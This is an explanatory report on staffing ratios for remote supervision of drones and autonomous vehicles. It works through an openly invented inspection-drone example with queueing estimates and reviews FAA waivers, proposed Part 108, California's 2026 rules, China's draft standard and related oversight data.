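The file should begin with the conditions the ratio covers. A ratio that holds for daylight inspections in light wind may fail at dusk in gusts, and a pilot who also answers customers' calls has less time to supervise than one who had no other duties in the trial.

The capacity estimate gives an upper limit, and the trial shows whether real pilots can work at or near it. The company also needs a surge test, in which one event affects every drone, because the estimate assumes independent requests and an ordinary trial may not include a surge.

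The harm caused by an operator's late answer depends on what the drone does when nobody is attending to it. The company should demonstrate with real drones that this behavior is safe, and record how long it stays safe. For example, if a drone has enough battery to hover for six minutes, hovering is safe only for that long.

The file should also list the events that trigger a lower ratio. One person on shift should be able to lower it immediately. If only a manager can do so, a pilot on a windy evening has to find the manager or keep working beyond the tested limit. Raising the ratio should require new evidence.

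This page is for an invented company that inspects rural power lines. The times and trial results are also invented, but the waiting-time estimates are calculated from those times under the same queueing assumptions as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ratio | One pilot to four drones in the air (1:4) |
| Conditions | Daylight, wind below 10 m/s, rural lines, software version 6.2, trained pilots with no other duties, shifts of up to six hours with breaks |
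| Demand | Each drone flies for 10 minutes on average before it needs the pilot, who then takes 30 seconds |
| Time allowed | 90 seconds from the alert to the edge of closed airspace, so the pilot must start within 60 |
| Capacity estimate | Fan-out is 21. With four drones, the pilot is busy 19% of the time and starts too late on 2% of requests. The company's limit of 5% would allow six drones |
| Trial | 20 pilots worked full shifts. With six drones, five of them had no spare capacity. With four, all had some, but one missed a stalled drone that sent no alert |
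| Correction | The company added an alarm for lack of progress. Another 20 pilots repeated the test, and all responded in time |
| Surge test | A closure affected all four drones. Pilots reached the last one after about 90 seconds, which was too late, but it stopped at the boundary by itself in all 20 runs |
| Safe state | The drone hovers for up to six minutes, then lands at a surveyed site. The company cut the link to one drone, then to all four, to check this in flight |
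| Lower to 1:2 | Wind above 8 m/s, a new software version, or two late answers in an hour |
| Stop flying | Alerts fail, or a drone does not hover when it should |
| Not covered | Night, smoke, towns, or a pilot who falls ill during the shift |
| Who decides | The pilot or shift leader can lower the ratio. Only the safety manager can raise it |

An auditor should examine the surge test most closely. The ratio passes only because the drones stop by themselves, so the company has to know how reliably they stop. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Drones are easier to test than pilots, and 300 stops without a failure would lower that limit to 1%.

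The page also specifies that the four drones are in the air, because a company can quote very different ratios for the same job. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports that the security company Sunflower Labs may fly up to six drones per pilot at once. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so the company counts at least 18 deployed systems per pilot.

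### US waivers for one pilot and several drones

A person may not act as remote pilot of more than one drone at a time under the US federal rule quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit.

*The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer Skydio, describes waivers that let one pilot oversee up to four drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The Las Vegas police received one in September 2025 and the New York Power Authority in January 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that twelve more public safety agencies had received waivers under a streamlined process.

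According to Skydio, the central question for applicants was how a pilot could supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Its answer is automation that returns a drone if the battery runs low or the connection fails, and lets the pilot pause, lower or recall the whole fleet with one click. These features should reduce workload, but the article gives no measurements of it. DroneXL notes that the announcement did not include the waivers' specific conditions.

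The FAA now allows some operators more than four drones per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Falcon Unmanned Systems has allowed up to 12 since September 2025. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Skydio itself has allowed up to 20 since July 8, 2026.

Both certificates limit what the drones may do as well as the number of drones. The drones must follow preplanned routes inside an electronic boundary, stay low, carry parachutes and not linger over bystanders. Falcon's may not fly at night. Skydio's may weigh no more than 6 pounds, and one drone's failure must not interfere with another. The pilot must receive alerts if a drone loses its link, performs poorly or leaves its area. These conditions reduce the number of decisions a pilot has to make and the harm a bad decision can cause.

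Neither certificate includes a measured workload, a request rate or a maximum waiting time. Both refer to the company's application for details such as the alerts, and both allow manual flight when necessary. A pilot who is flying one drone by hand can hardly watch the other 19. Falcon's pilots must have every controller clearly marked and within easy reach, which helps them find the right one but doesn't give them time to use several at once. The number 20 is therefore a legal maximum for a restricted kind of flight, and weak evidence that a pilot can keep track of 20 drones or that a police pilot responding to emergencies could supervise more than four.

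### The proposed Part 108 rule

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace many individual waivers with a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, but it would not set a general staffing ratio. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly multiple drones. In larger or riskier operations, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would not need a pilot certificate.

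The proposal sets fleet limits per company, which readers could mistake for staffing ratios. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company with a permit for lower-risk flights could use up to 100 drones for package delivery or 25 for surveying. These limits do not specify how many people supervise the fleet.

Operators would also have to record the time and duration of each flight and the staff assigned to it. An inspector could use these records to work out how many drones each person had in the air and compare that with the approved number.

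The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, and has until December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since July 10, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final version would closely resemble the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

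### Response times in California

On April 28, 2026, California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles that set response times for companies (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must respond to a first responder's call within 30 seconds. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV's announcement also lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, but no maximum number of cars per person.

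A response-time limit still affects staffing. Suppose a hotline receives 12 calls an hour at random, lasting five minutes on average. That is enough work to occupy one person completely. With two people, about 30% of callers would wait more than 30 seconds. With three, about 7% would, and with four, fewer than 2%. A company that plans for average demand would therefore have far too few people. A 30-second limit also covers only the time taken to answer, so a company could meet it while the caller's fire engine remains blocked.

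California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or operating conditions. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet reduction with the robotaxi company Cruise. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. A fleet reduction immediately relieves an overloaded remote team, provided the company does not cut the team as well.

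### China's draft standard

China's draft, "Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems of Intelligent Connected Vehicles" (translated title), concentrates on the vehicle. Its drafters completed the version for final approval on June 16, 2026. According to the column by 凤凰网, the draft would require a car to handle an unstable connection or a loss of remote assistance by itself, but sets no staffing number or response time.

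This would make safety depend less on the ratio, but the car's strategy only has to be "reasonable". In Wuhan, cars ended up stationary in fast lanes because they stopped where they were.

| Rule | Vehicles per person | Response time | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA waivers | A maximum in each waiver, such as 4, 12 or 20 | None in the Falcon and Skydio certificates | Alerts, boundaries, automatic emergency actions, training |
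| Proposed Part 108 | No general number | None in the fact sheet | Case-by-case approval, supervision, records |
| California's 2026 rules | None in the DMV's announcement | 30 seconds for calls, two minutes for orders to leave an area | Training and licensing of remote staff, reports |
| China's draft, as reported | None | None | The car must cope without remote help |

### What outsiders can check

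Outsiders can read the FAA's certificates but usually cannot see the data behind a company's ratio. All seven companies investigated by Senator Edward J. Markey's office declined to say how often remote staff help their cars, according to the office's March 2026 report.

The senator's report does not give the companies' reasons for declining. It does include their general defense that the software can drive safely without remote assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. In the Austin school bus case, the software did not ignore such advice. Several companies added that a car often tries to reach a minimal risk condition if it can't communicate with its assistant in time.

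A company could fairly object that a request rate alone is misleading, since a cautious car that asks often may be safer than one that rarely asks. Publishing waiting times and wrong answers with the rate would largely meet this objection.

The companies disclosed more about delays in the connection:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
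| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay for overseas staff. Both claims can be true, because the figures do not separate the effects of distance and the network.

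These delays matter most for remote driving, where research cited by the office suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 4 meters in that time. According to the office, no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. For staffing, the difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds is tiny compared with the 44 seconds people needed to resolve a request in Schrank and colleagues' experiment. The time a request waits for a free assistant would be much more informative, but the senator's report has no figures for it.

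California's new reports will help somewhat. Companies must report how long an immobilized car stood in a traffic lane, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But the rules count a car as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely, so a car that waits 40 minutes for advice and then drives on would not count. The Assembly's briefing cites the San Francisco blackout as an example of immobilization, but nearly all the stops that Waymo reported ended with the car driving on by itself.

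The state has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which recorded when test vehicles left autonomous mode. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. They were also a poor substitute for data on remote assistance, since a car can receive advice without leaving autonomous mode.

### NASA's search for the smallest safe crew

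The NASA-sponsored Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, is developing methods that could make ratios easier to justify. Its members come from government, industry and universities. According to Military Aerospace, the group aims to find the smallest number of operators, m, who can safely oversee N aircraft without overload, underload or worse performance.

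The earlier fan-out example shows why the group looks at whole crews. Each drone flies for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Suppose any operator can take any request, and no more than 5% of requests may wait longer than 20 seconds.

| Operators sharing the fleet | Most drones they can supervise | Each operator busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 3 | 17 | 56% |

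The smallest crew for eight drones is therefore two people, although one person alone could supervise only two drones. A company that tested single operators and multiplied the result would hire four. But the calculation again assumes that requests are independent, and a crew of two would have much less help available than a crew of four if requests surged.

One subgroup is developing simulations of when people must intervene, so that companies can assess safety before they apply to the FAA. Another is working on common measures of workload, system performance and safety, and a third on how to manage fleets that share airspace with other traffic. The simulations will need realistic intervention rates, and the robotaxi companies declined to give Senator Markey theirs. As of February 2026, the group was still developing these methods, so companies can't yet use them as a standard.

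### Monthly operating records

Once the drones are in service, the company can compare its assumptions with what happens. It should review at least these records every month:

| Record | How to measure it | What an increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per flying hour, separated by type, weather and software version | The drones need more help, or the work has become harder |
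| Waiting time | The share of requests that staff start too late, and the longest wait | Too few staff, slower answers or requests that arrive together |
| Wrong answers | A second pilot judges a random sample without seeing the first answer | Rushed checks, unclear questions or fading skill |
| Near misses | Close approaches and last-second stops in the logs, plus staff reports | More danger, or more willingness to report it |
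| Peak simultaneous requests | The most drones needing help at once, and for how long | A common cause, such as weather or a network fault |

The company should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. It should also record how many drones each pilot had in the air when a problem occurred, because a monthly average of 1:3 can include an hour at 1:6.

Simultaneous requests are a direct test of the capacity estimate. If requests in the invented inspection fleet were independent, three or more of a pilot's drones would need her at once for about one minute in six hours of flying. If the log shows ten minutes, the requests probably have a common cause, and the estimate of 2% late starts is too low.

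### When a ratio no longer holds

A software update can make a ratio unsafe even if it reduces the number of requests. Suppose an update to the inspection drones removes the easy questions and leaves the difficult ones:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying time before a request | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average time to deal with it | 30 seconds | 75 seconds |
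| Requests per drone per flying hour | 6 | 4 |
| Pilot busy | 19% | 30% |
| Requests that the pilot starts too late | 2% | 19% |

Requests fall by a third and the pilot is still far below 70% utilization, but almost one answer in five is late. She now needs 75 of the 90 seconds to decide, so a drone can't wait more than 15 seconds for her to start. Even with two drones, she would start about 6% of her answers too late. The company would have to return to one drone per pilot, give earlier alerts, or show that it can tolerate many more drones hovering at the boundary.

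The FAA's waiver for Skydio requires a check flight after a software change that may appreciably affect how a drone flies. That is sensible, but one flight can't show how often 20 drones will request help or how difficult those requests will be to handle. A company should first introduce an update on a few drones, with fewer drones per operator, and compare them with drones running the old version in similar conditions.

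Other changes can invalidate the ratio even if nobody alters it. A new drone model may stop more often in wind, or a contract may move the work from farmland to a town. New hires may never have flown by hand. Growth can cause trouble even if the company hires pilots in proportion, because a storm or faulty update affects more drones at once, while the recovery crew and the emergency hotline may not have grown. More frequent hovering, longer interactions and repeated requests from pilots for a lower ratio are reasons to lower it before an accident happens.

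A first month without errors is weak evidence that a change was safe. If pilots normally give one wrong answer in 1,000, a run of 1,000 requests will contain no wrong answers about 37% of the time. Even if an update had doubled the error rate, this would still happen about 14% of the time. The company should keep the lower ratio until it has enough requests to detect an increase that matters, and test the rare, dangerous cases in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur in service.
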